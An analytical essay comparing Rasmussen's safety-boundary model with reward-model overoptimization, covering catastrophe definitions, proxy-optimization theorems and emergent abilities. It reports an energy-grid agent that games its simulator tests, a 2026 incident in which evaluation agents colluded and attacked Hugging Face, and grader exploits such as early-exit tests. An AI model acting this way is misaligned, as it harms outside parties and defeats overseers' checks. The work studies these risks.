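Risk can also rise without drift. The boiler of a nuclear plant normally contains both steam and liquid water. The steam compresses easily, so it absorbs small disturbances. If liquid fills the boiler, its behaviour changes suddenly and becomes hard to control. Operators then say that the boiler has "gone solid". *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applies the phrase to hospitals with no spare beds.

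In one of their cases, a patient was ready to leave the operating room, but the recovery room was full. One of the patients there was waiting for a bed in intensive care. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by someone who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to pick them up. A relative's late arrival could therefore hold up an operating room. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks.

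Cook and Rasmussen represent the state of an organisation as an operating point that moves inside Rasmussen's three boundaries. When a hospital goes solid, a delay in one unit affects all the others, so the operating point makes much larger movements, though it doesn't necessarily move closer to the safety boundary on average. In the calculation above, if usual practice stays the same at a distance of 4 but the standard deviation doubles, the effect is the same as halving the distance, and the average wait for a crossing falls from 86 years to six weeks.

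Cook and Rasmussen also describe a marginal boundary, a working limit that organisations set some way inside the real one. When staff cross the working limit and nothing bad happens, the organisation is tempted to move it outward, which they call "marginal creep". The steadily lengthening maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines fit this description well. A hospital that has crept outward for years and then goes solid has a smaller margin and larger movements of its operating point.

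Cook and Rasmussen's argument is mainly conceptual, supported by cases. They don't measure accident rates before and after a hospital goes solid, and they acknowledge that there is little research on how to track an operating point. They say that going solid makes accidents more likely and recovery more difficult, but doesn't directly produce accidents.

A 2021 computer simulation of Rasmussen's model produced organisations that drift toward the margin and operate at a high risk of catastrophe. This shows that his proposed mechanisms are enough to produce the behaviour he described. The simulation is weaker evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built those mechanisms in.

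### Brittleness and cliff edges

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) uses "brittleness" to mean a rapid fall-off or collapse in performance beyond the boundary. Woods calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch further when a surprise tests the system's limits. A hospital that can open a spare ward during an epidemic has some of this ability, while one that has gone solid has very little.

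*Transgressing the boundaries*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, says that for Rasmussen, cost pressure pushes work toward a single safety boundary, whereas for Woods, it changes how a system behaves at its several boundaries. The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. Rasmussen's warning about redesigns that make loss of control more abrupt is also about behaviour at the boundary, and going solid is an example of efficiency making a system more brittle. Woods does put more emphasis on boundaries that move, as he explains in Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*.

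The nuclear industry's term for an especially sharp boundary is "cliff edge effect", which the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as severely abnormal conditions that follow when a small deviation in some parameter abruptly moves a facility from one state to another. For example, if a sea wall protects a plant's emergency generators, a flood that stops just below the top of the wall does no damage, but a slightly higher one could disable every generator at once.

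One lesson of the Fukushima Daiichi accident was that plants need enough margin to avoid cliff edge effects, according to *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), the engineering firm SGH's summary of an IAEA publication. Designers can build a higher flood wall, which moves the edge further away. They can also put the generators on different levels, so that a rising flood disables them one by one, which makes the edge less steep. The industry's use of a special term for cliff edges suggests that not every safety boundary is one.

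### Which hazards can people manage from averages?

Rasmussen's diagram plots accident frequency against loss on logarithmic scales and divides hazards into three classes. The line showing what society accepts slopes down at 45 degrees, so frequency times loss is constant along it. A society that accepts a loss of $1 million once a year would therefore accept a loss of $1 billion once in a thousand years.

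The first class consists of frequent, small accidents, such as injuries on a construction site. There are enough of them for a company to measure its safety directly by counting injuries that keep people off work. If the average count falls, the site has probably become safer, at least from injuries of this kind. Managers can therefore try a change and see whether it works.

Hotel fires, train collisions, plane crashes and ferry disasters belong to the second class. They are too rare for a single company to learn much from its own accident rate, so industries have improved safety mainly by investigating each major accident and adding defences against a repeat. Managers then monitor whether those defences are still in place. On ro-ro ferries, the defences have to prevent an accident from starting, because its course depends too much on circumstances to rely on stopping it midway. A chemical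 plant with a stable layout and several barriers offers more chances to stop an accident after it has begun.

The third class contains very large and very rare accidents, such as a nuclear meltdown. The acceptable time between them is so long that designers can't wait to learn from accidents, so they have to predict how the defences could fail, using probabilistic risk analysis. Operators can test each pump or valve often enough to estimate how frequently it fails, and analysts combine these estimates to calculate the chance that all the defences fail together. That chance may be far too small to check by observation.

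The calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, and Rasmussen gives a strong reason to doubt this. He says court reports show that a systematic migration under cost pressure led to Bhopal, Chernobyl, Zeebrugge and other disasters, rather than a coincidence of independent failures. If the same budget cut reduces maintenance on all three defences in the earlier example, multiplying their old failure rates gives an estimate of accident risk that is much too low. Rasmussen proposes treating the assumptions behind the analysis as operating requirements and continually updating the analysis with data from the running plant. This helps with the erosion of known defences, but not with accidents the analysts never thought of.

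A company usually faces several classes of hazard at once, so a good record on one doesn't show that the others are under control. A chemical plant could reduce its slips and falls for ten years while its emergency valves rust.

### Knowing where the boundary is

One criticism of Rasmussen's model is that people learn where the boundary was only after an accident. Cook and Rasmussen largely concede this, writing that "only accidents provide unambiguous information about its position". Dekker similarly observes that failed defences are easy to find after an accident but much harder to recognise beforehand from inside the organisation. The model also risks circular reasoning, because if investigators place the boundary wherever an accident happened, the model can explain any accident but can't predict one.

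Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, reply that risk management shouldn't wait for accidents. They propose that an organisation measure its present level of safety, compare it with an explicit target and correct the difference. Rasmussen had already argued for making boundaries visible to the people who work near them. But he also wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and critics think the measurement this proposal requires is missing.

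I find the reply convincing only for some systems. Naval architects can calculate how far a ship can heel before it rolls over, and mechanics can measure a worn thread against a limit in thousandths of an inch. In both cases, people can estimate the distance to the boundary without crossing it, even if they often fail to. Rasmussen thought predictive analysis could do this for tightly structured systems such as power plants, but he called identifying the boundary in less structured work a research issue.

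Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that engineers keep changing the architecture of a software system, so a model of its normal behaviour can go out of date before a rare boundary event tests it. Many of the available signals are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort, so when one rises, others must fall. Standard anomaly detectors can mistake a harmless trade-off of this kind for growing risk. Krasnovsky proposes tracking these shares with methods designed for them. This might make drift easier to detect, but detecting drift doesn't by itself show how far away the boundary is.

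## Is the peak of a reward curve a safety boundary?

The average gold reward is highest at the peak of a reward curve. The analogy with Rasmussen's model puts the safety boundary there because further progress on the proxy does harm. The rest of the analogy, set out in the table, assumes that the boundary is at the peak.

| Element | Optimizing against a reward model | Rasmussen's model |
|---|---|---|
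| State | The probabilities the model gives to possible answers | The way people currently do their work |
| Pressure | Toward higher proxy reward | Toward less effort and lower cost |
| Boundary | The peak of the average gold reward | The point where people may lose control of a hazardous process |
| Margin | The KL divergence left before the peak | The distance from usual practice to the boundary |
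| Counter-pressure | A KL penalty, or stopping early | Safety campaigns |
| Loss just past the boundary | A little average quality | Possibly a ship and many lives |
| Way back | Load an earlier version of the model | Often none |

The state and the pressure correspond well, and the counter-pressure corresponds partly. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold reward levelled off earlier, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A safety campaign similarly holds people back from the boundary without moving it, but its effect wears off, while a KL penalty keeps its strength as long as it is part of the reward.

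The last two rows don't match. A model just past the peak is nearly as good as it was at the peak, whereas a ferry just past its boundary may be sinking. A developer who overshoots can load an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. This doesn't undo the effects of the model's answers, but a training run has hardly any such effects if the answers go only to a reward model.

Rasmussen's model can produce a peak too, but that peak lies well short of the boundary. In the earlier example of daily variation, an organisation at a distance of 4 has a 0.003% chance of crossing the boundary on a given day, and at a distance of 3 the chance is 0.13%. Suppose each unit of drift saves $10,000 a day and an accident costs $10 million. Drifting from 4 to 3 then adds about $13,000 a day in expected accident costs, which is more than it saves. Net savings peak at a distance of 3.46, where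 an accident happens about once in ten years.

A plot of this balance against drift would rise, peak and fall smoothly, like a reward curve, even though every accident in the example is sudden and total. The peak of a reward curve is therefore more like the point where further savings stop being worth the risk than the safety boundary. This comparison assumes that the plotted quantity includes losses from accidents.

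### Other places to put the boundary

Another possible boundary is the point where the gold reward falls back to the starting model's score, since past it the developer would have done better not to optimize at all. But the starting model in Gao and colleagues' experiments could already follow instructions, so a model at that point is still a usable assistant by the gold model's measure.

The point where the gold reward falls fastest is also a poor candidate for a safety boundary, because its location depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, and a real boundary's location shouldn't. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, if the axis is the KL divergence, the decline is steepest exactly where the gold reward returns to its starting value. If the axis is the square root of the KL divergence, which the formula uses, the decline keeps getting steeper forever.

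A better candidate for a safety boundary would be the point where a model starts to manipulate its grader or interfere with things outside its task. The smooth curves don't show where that point is, since Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate anything.

### What the gold reward leaves out

The gold model scores the text of an answer without any information about what happens when someone acts on it. Suppose a chatbot suggests a command that deletes a folder. One user has a backup and loses five minutes, while another loses the only copy of a thesis. The gold reward is the same in both cases because the text is the same.

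The scale of the gold reward also comes from ordinary answers. Comparisons between pairs of answers show which one people prefer, but once nearly everyone agrees, they show very little about how much worse the other one is. In the usual formula, an answer whose reward is r points lower wins a share 1/(1 + eʳ) of comparisons. An answer 5 points lower wins about 1 comparison in 150, and one 10 points lower wins about 1 in 22,000. An insulting answer and a lethal one might both lose almost every comparison with a good answer, so it would take a huge number of comparisons to learn that the lethal one is a million times worse.

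People can also misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A gold model trained on the same judgements would presumably have given this behaviour a high score. Gao and colleagues treat such mistakes as part of the main limitation of their work.

A low gold reward can also overstate the harm. A chatbot that replies in gibberish may score very low, but the user can close the window and be about as well off as before. When a chatbot only answers questions, much of the potential harm is visible in the text, and a careful grader could recognise some of it. This is less true of an agent that edits files or sends payments, because the same action can be harmless on one system and ruinous on another.

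### Catastrophe as a matter of degree

Judging whether a fall in quality is catastrophic requires a reference point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two. The *baseline value*, B, is the value people can expect if nobody deploys an AI agent and human activity continues. An agent that achieves less than B does harm, but that harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition needs a second reference point to distinguish minor harm from catastrophe.

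Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product of some other goal, just as people who clear a rainforest harm its animals without wanting to. They therefore use the *orthogonal value*, O, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They don't use the worst possible outcome because only an agent that deliberately worked against people would aim for it. Formally, the course of events must be statistically independent of human preferences, and its probability distribution must be the one that takes the shortest computer program to describe.

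Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

When V lies between the two reference points, the largest η that satisfies this is (B − V)/(B − O), the share of the gap that the agent has destroyed.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid. One randomly placed cell is good and another is bad. The reward at each step is close to 1 near the good cell and close to −1 near the bad one, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. Human activity has already brought the state fairly close to the good cell, and without an agent the state has an 80% chance of moving one cell closer at each step. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. A path that ignores where the two cells are is as likely to pass near one as near the other, so the orthogonal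 value is 0.

In this grid, an agent with a performance of 8 is better than no agent. An agent with a performance of 7.5 is harmful, but only to a degree of 0.04, a bit like the robot with the vase. At 3.9, an agent has destroyed half the baseline value, and at 0 it has destroyed all of it. A malicious agent that headed for the bad cell could push performance below 0.

No walk across a grid would count as a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also discuss the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks. A world with a billion cells and 440 kinds of block has so many arrangements that one picked at random almost certainly contains no buildings or parks. The orthogonal value is therefore roughly the value of losing the whole city. This is much worse than broken windows but better than a city designed to horrify its owner, which random blocks are just as unlikely to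 produce. An agent that chose its moves at random would do far less damage than a random rearrangement of the blocks, because it would mostly wander.

We can't place a reward curve on this scale, because the curve's zero is another AI model's score and its plot shows neither B nor O. A 7% fall from the peak could leave performance well above B or, in principle, below it if the starting model was already doing harm.

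The definition also has weaknesses. The shortest program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological, but acknowledge that they can't fundamentally explain why simple distributions are bad in ordinary languages. It's also hard to see how anyone would estimate the orthogonal value for a real economy.

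The definition also uses an expected value, so a 10% chance of losing everything, with the baseline value otherwise, has the same degree, 0.1, as the certain loss of a tenth. If the agent did enough good in the other 90% of cases, its performance would exceed B and wouldn't count as harmful. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is at stake, and few ship passengers would accept a 10% chance of dying in exchange for a better voyage.

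### Harm that requires competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which optimizing a proxy leads to catastrophe. The proxy must be fixed in advance and must be "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on outcomes. For example, a reward for curing a disease by any method is consequentialist, but a reward for imitating doctors is not. The agent must also know its environment and choose the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward.

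Under these conditions an incompetent agent is fairly safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and doesn't get up. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to suit that goal, and most possible arrangements of the world would be bad for people.

Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it will probably never get a change accepted. Suppose instead that it is highly competent, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The grid now appears to be running better, but a large blackout has become more likely.

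This is close to what Rasmussen describes, since each change improves the figures managers watch while reducing the margin. The average of the outage figures would improve steadily until the blackout. A designer could add a penalty for loosening thresholds, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to rule out one by one.

They support this with a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about what people want. Let v be the lowest acceptable performance, and let e be the performance of an agent with an unrelated goal (strictly, its mean plus half its standard deviation). Let p be the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. Then the proxy must contain at least

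(1/p) × D(v ‖ e)

bits, where D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and e. The factor 1/p appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome isn't enough, so the proxy has to supply a long list of alternatives.

With v = 0.5 and e = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 26 times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train each proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

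These estimates seem too pessimistic. A designer only has to pick out some safe outcomes, not describe one in full, and picking them out takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. Reward models also usually start from language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a good deal of information about what people want. That information counts toward the bound too, so the designer doesn't have to supply all of it.

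The assumption about how outcomes relate is harder to accept. In the main theorem, the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether a blackout one second longer is bad. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. To keep the bound large, they assume that a whole group is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. But an engineer can often guarantee that the lights stay on without being able to guarantee a particular set of log files. If a capable agent can reliably reach some large group of outcomes, p for that group is close to 1, and the required information shrinks to a few bits.

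It is also unclear how many current systems meet the conditions. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. But they acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed weights, which doesn't explicitly optimize an objective while in use. They leave open whether such a model still behaves as if it did. A reward model that scores a chatbot's answer before anyone acts on it arguably evaluates the action rather than its outcome, so the theory may not apply to most of the usual reward curves. It applies better to agents that are rewarded for the state in which they leave a computer.

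If the conditions hold, limiting the agent's capability can help. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", which shows that an agent optimizing a proxy with very little information can still do better than a harmless, uninformed agent if the optimization is weak enough. Their limited agent maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a harmless starting distribution. This is essentially the KL penalty used in language-model training, with λ setting the strength of optimization. The theorem guarantees that some λ gives an improvement for a suitable proxy, but it doesn't identify that λ or how quickly performance falls when λ is too large.

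A small example shows why the speed matters. Suppose an agent starts with equal chances of choosing any of a million plans. One plan is disastrous and has a proxy reward of 1, while the others are harmless and have a proxy reward of 0.5. The agent picks the disastrous plan about once in 7,000 attempts at λ = 10, 1% of the time at λ = 18, and 99% of the time at λ = 37. The average changes smoothly, but if a developer found that λ = 10 worked well and then quadrupled the optimization to λ = 40, the agent would almost certainly choose the disastrous plan.

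### Losses without a floor

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an older and simpler model, in which the problem comes from what the proxy omits. People value several attributes of the world, such as health and leisure. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes.

One of their examples is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. As it shifts attention toward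 revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with 5 units of each attribute. The total then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two fall to zero. Over the whole shift, the proxy rises from 6 to 14.1.

The total rises, peaks and falls, and Gao and colleagues say the curves in this model look very similar to their own. The loss is also limited, because the sum of squares penalizes negative amounts too, so the system has no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero.

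Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general results are more alarming. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute a little further and gain on the proxy. They also prove that utility can fall below any level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second result requires compactness, which here means roughly that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays within the resource constraint and utility stays above a fixed level.

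One NeurIPS referee for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) thought that its results came mostly from its assumptions. In published comments, the referee paraphrased the compactness theorem as, in effect, the claim that moving arbitrarily far does unlimited damage unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing unlimited damage. Another referee objected that the model assumes a general-purpose agent, whereas engineers design and test real systems for specific tasks. That objection is weaker now that companies sell agents for open-ended work.

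In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and often it can't. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, the proxy includes only happiness, and the world starts with 2 units of each. Optimizing the proxy leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the original total of 4. If the world had started with 3 units of each, the same final state would be a clear loss.

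Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy can do great harm without reaching it.

Neth suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. A system that maximizes the proxy then does not reach a best state, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and letting it fall to that minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Proxy optimization then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance holds in the example that starts with 3 units of each attribute, but not in the one that starts with 2.

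Neither condition implies a catastrophe. They correspond to two points on a reward curve, the peak and the return to the starting value, but whether a decline is severe depends only on the size of the loss. Neth also points out that these results concern the long run and give no rate of decline. A gentle reward curve could therefore be followed by unlimited losses or by a decline that soon levels off.

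Neth considers one remedy, which is to optimize the proxy until things seem to be getting worse and then stop. This requires only a rough sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, which is easy to check in an experiment with a gold reward. The ferry company had no such signal, and a warning that comes with the accident is useless unless there is still something like Rasmussen's recovery zone. Stopping an AI system also requires that it let people switch it off.

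### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation harmed an outside company. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were the likely attackers.

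METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

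A score for completing an evaluation would not normally include damage to an unrelated company, so a plot of the agents' average score over those days could have looked ordinary while Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in. OpenAI could stop the agents or return to an earlier model, but neither would undo the break-in. The attack also required competence, consistent with Marklund and colleagues' argument, since a much weaker agent would probably have failed to get in.

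However, the incident is not a measured case of overoptimization. It happened in an evaluation, and METR's finding about motive doesn't show that training against a flawed reward caused the agents' interest in the scorer. Nobody has published a reward curve for these agents that would show whether they were past a peak. The harm to Hugging Face was serious, but far less than the loss of everything people have built, which is a degree of 1 on Marklund and colleagues' scale.

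## How an average can hide sudden failures

The averaged reward curves fall gently, but an average can fall gently even if every case in it fails abruptly.

### One riddle, 30,000 answers

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues follow one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", through best-of-n. The proxy is a small reward model with 12 million parameters.

| Draws (n) | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
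|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward cannot fall as n grows, but the gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The gold reward stays at −0.34 while n grows tenfold, then jumps by 0.61 when the selected answer changes from the tornado to the bore hole. The gold model also scores the pothole higher than the correct answer, the sponge, so its scores may not reliably show which answers are right here.

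Any single prompt would produce a staircase of this kind. New draws replace the selected answer less and less often as n grows, so the answer changes only about ten times on average in 30,000 draws, and the gold reward stays the same between changes.

Gao and colleagues note that the trend is less clean for single questions than for the average over many. This riddle illustrates the point but doesn't test it, because another set of samples would have produced a different series of steps. The stakes are also low, since the worst outcome is a silly answer.

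### A thousand thresholds

A simple model shows how sudden failures can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts. Each is worth +1 until the optimization distance d reaches that prompt's own threshold, and −1 afterwards. The thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of s. The average reward is then

R = 1 − 2Φ((d − 6)/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table gives the average for a wide spread of thresholds and a narrow one.

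| Distance d | Average if s = 1.5 | Average if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 5.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.1 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| 7.5 | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 9 | −0.95 | −1.00 |

The average falls from 0.95 to −0.95 over six units of distance with the wide spread, and over 0.2 units with the narrow spread. In both columns, every prompt fails the same way, by jumping from +1 to −1. The slope of the average depends only on how many thresholds lie close to the current distance, not on how suddenly each prompt fails.

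The wide spread also gives a developer more warning. At d = 4.5, 16% of the prompts have already failed, and the average has dropped by about a third of a point. With the narrow spread, there is a 3% chance that any of the thousand prompts has failed by d = 5.8, and nearly all have failed by 6.2. A gentle curve is therefore evidence that failures large enough to move the average did not all happen together within the measured range. This gives some reassurance to a developer who cares about overall quality, but much less to a user who depends on one kind of prompt.

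The average alone can't show whether individual prompts fail suddenly. If all 1,000 prompts declined together along the curve for s = 1.5, the average would be the same. But at d = 6, about half the prompts would score +1 and half −1 if they failed suddenly, whereas all of them would score 0 if they declined together. An experimenter who has computed the average already has these individual scores and could compare each prompt's score with its earlier one.

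### Smooth curves from discrete steps

As developers train larger language models on more data, the average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, falls along a smooth and predictable curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument above more fully by deriving such a curve from discrete steps. It assumes that a model learns separate skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with those needed most often. It also assumes that the share of predictions that need the kth most needed skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

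Once a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the skills after n. Adding up their shares gives

avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α).

With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills cuts the avoidable loss by about 24%. The hundredth skill matters in only about 0.05% of predictions, so a model could learn it suddenly without visibly changing the average loss.

Michaud and colleagues then trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks with these frequencies. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, but the average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that discrete steps can produce a smooth curve. It doesn't show that they do so in ordinary language models, because the researchers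 designed the task to consist of separate skills.

The evidence from ordinary models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues also looked at the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it dropped at several. They suggest that the tokens in the second group depend on several skills. But they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

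In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes within a training run instead of across model sizes. They grouped examples whose loss changed at the same times. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this separated the examples by digit position. When they also split each change in loss according to the direction in which the model's weights had moved, they found a group of examples that required carrying a digit. When more of these breakthroughs happen at different times, the average loss hides each one better.

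In this research, the sudden steps are improvements. Nobody seems to have broken down a falling gold reward in the same way, so it is only a possibility that the smooth decline consists of many small collapses.

### When the scoring creates the jump

A pass-or-fail score can lead to the opposite mistake by making a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a model can either answer honestly or exploit its grader, and the probability of an exploit grows steadily. A tester who always takes the model's most likely answer will see no exploits when that probability is 49% and only exploits when it is 51%.

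This problem is central to a dispute over whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities for which performance stays near random until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above random. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

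Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance seemed to improve abruptly with size when the score required the whole answer to be right, but gradually when it counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. Small test sets also made the improvement look more abrupt. A model that answers 0.3% of questions correctly will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. With more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

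Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published claims about BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other marking multiple-choice answers right or wrong. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns. They also created an apparent jump in a smoothly improving image model by counting only the images it reconstructed to within a chosen error.

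This is strong evidence against many of the original claims, but Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities. A pass-or-fail score may also be the right measure. If an agent must complete 20 steps in a row to break into a server, and its reliability at each step rises from 80% to 97%, its chance of success rises from about 1% to 54%. Both the smooth improvement per step and the steep rise in successful break-ins are real. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the same multiplicative effect in abilities that combine several smoothly improving skills.

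### Jumps that survive a better score

Later work has found abrupt changes that remain even with smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, against the model's average training loss. Performance begins to improve only after the loss drops below a certain point, whether it is measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score.

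The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps on BIG-Bench. Their measure divides the range of a set of scores by the size of a typical step. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, it gives 85/10, or 8.5, which is below their threshold for emergence even though the last step is 70 points. The objection is fair, but four models aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change between the third and fourth sizes.

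Averaging over training runs can also hide sudden changes. Researchers often train the same model several times from different random starting weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the results of such runs on an addition task fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score based on the model's worst token. If larger models score in the higher cluster more often, the average over runs can rise smoothly even though few runs score near it.

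Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten runs of each size. In one task, the model had to complete a repeated string. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next, at a different point in each run.

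To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the change into the one before it. A specific internal change therefore explains much of the jump, which makes it hard to dismiss as an artefact of scoring. However, most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so a climb over several hundred steps would have looked just as sudden. The models were also small and the tasks simple.

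An abrupt change in behaviour can build up gradually. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly develop internal features with no visible benefit before they suddenly master a task. Like the wear on the aircraft's screw threads, such features might provide a warning before performance changes, if someone knows which ones to measure.

According to a more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

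### When failures would coincide

A reward curve has a cliff only if many prompts fail at about the same distance. This is unlikely with best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning an exploit that the model learns on one task can spread to others through the shared weights. Padding, for example, can raise the proxy reward on almost any prompt. An exploit of the grader could spread even more widely. If a coding test marks every program that exits early as correct, exiting early works whatever the program is supposed to do.

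Even if failures share a mechanism, they may not appear at the same time. Baherwani and colleagues tested several examples of the same copying task and found that the ability appeared at different training steps for different examples, even though the sets of attention heads involved overlapped almost five times as much as chance would predict. They speculate that a model may learn how to copy at one time and when to copy at another. A model could similarly discover an exploit on one prompt and only gradually apply it to the rest.

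Failures that share a prerequisite could begin closer together in time. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If many exploits all require the model to find the grader's code, none will work until it can, and then several may start working within a short time. Whether exploits of reward models begin together on different prompts seems to be an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to record when each prompt first fails, not just how many have failed so far.

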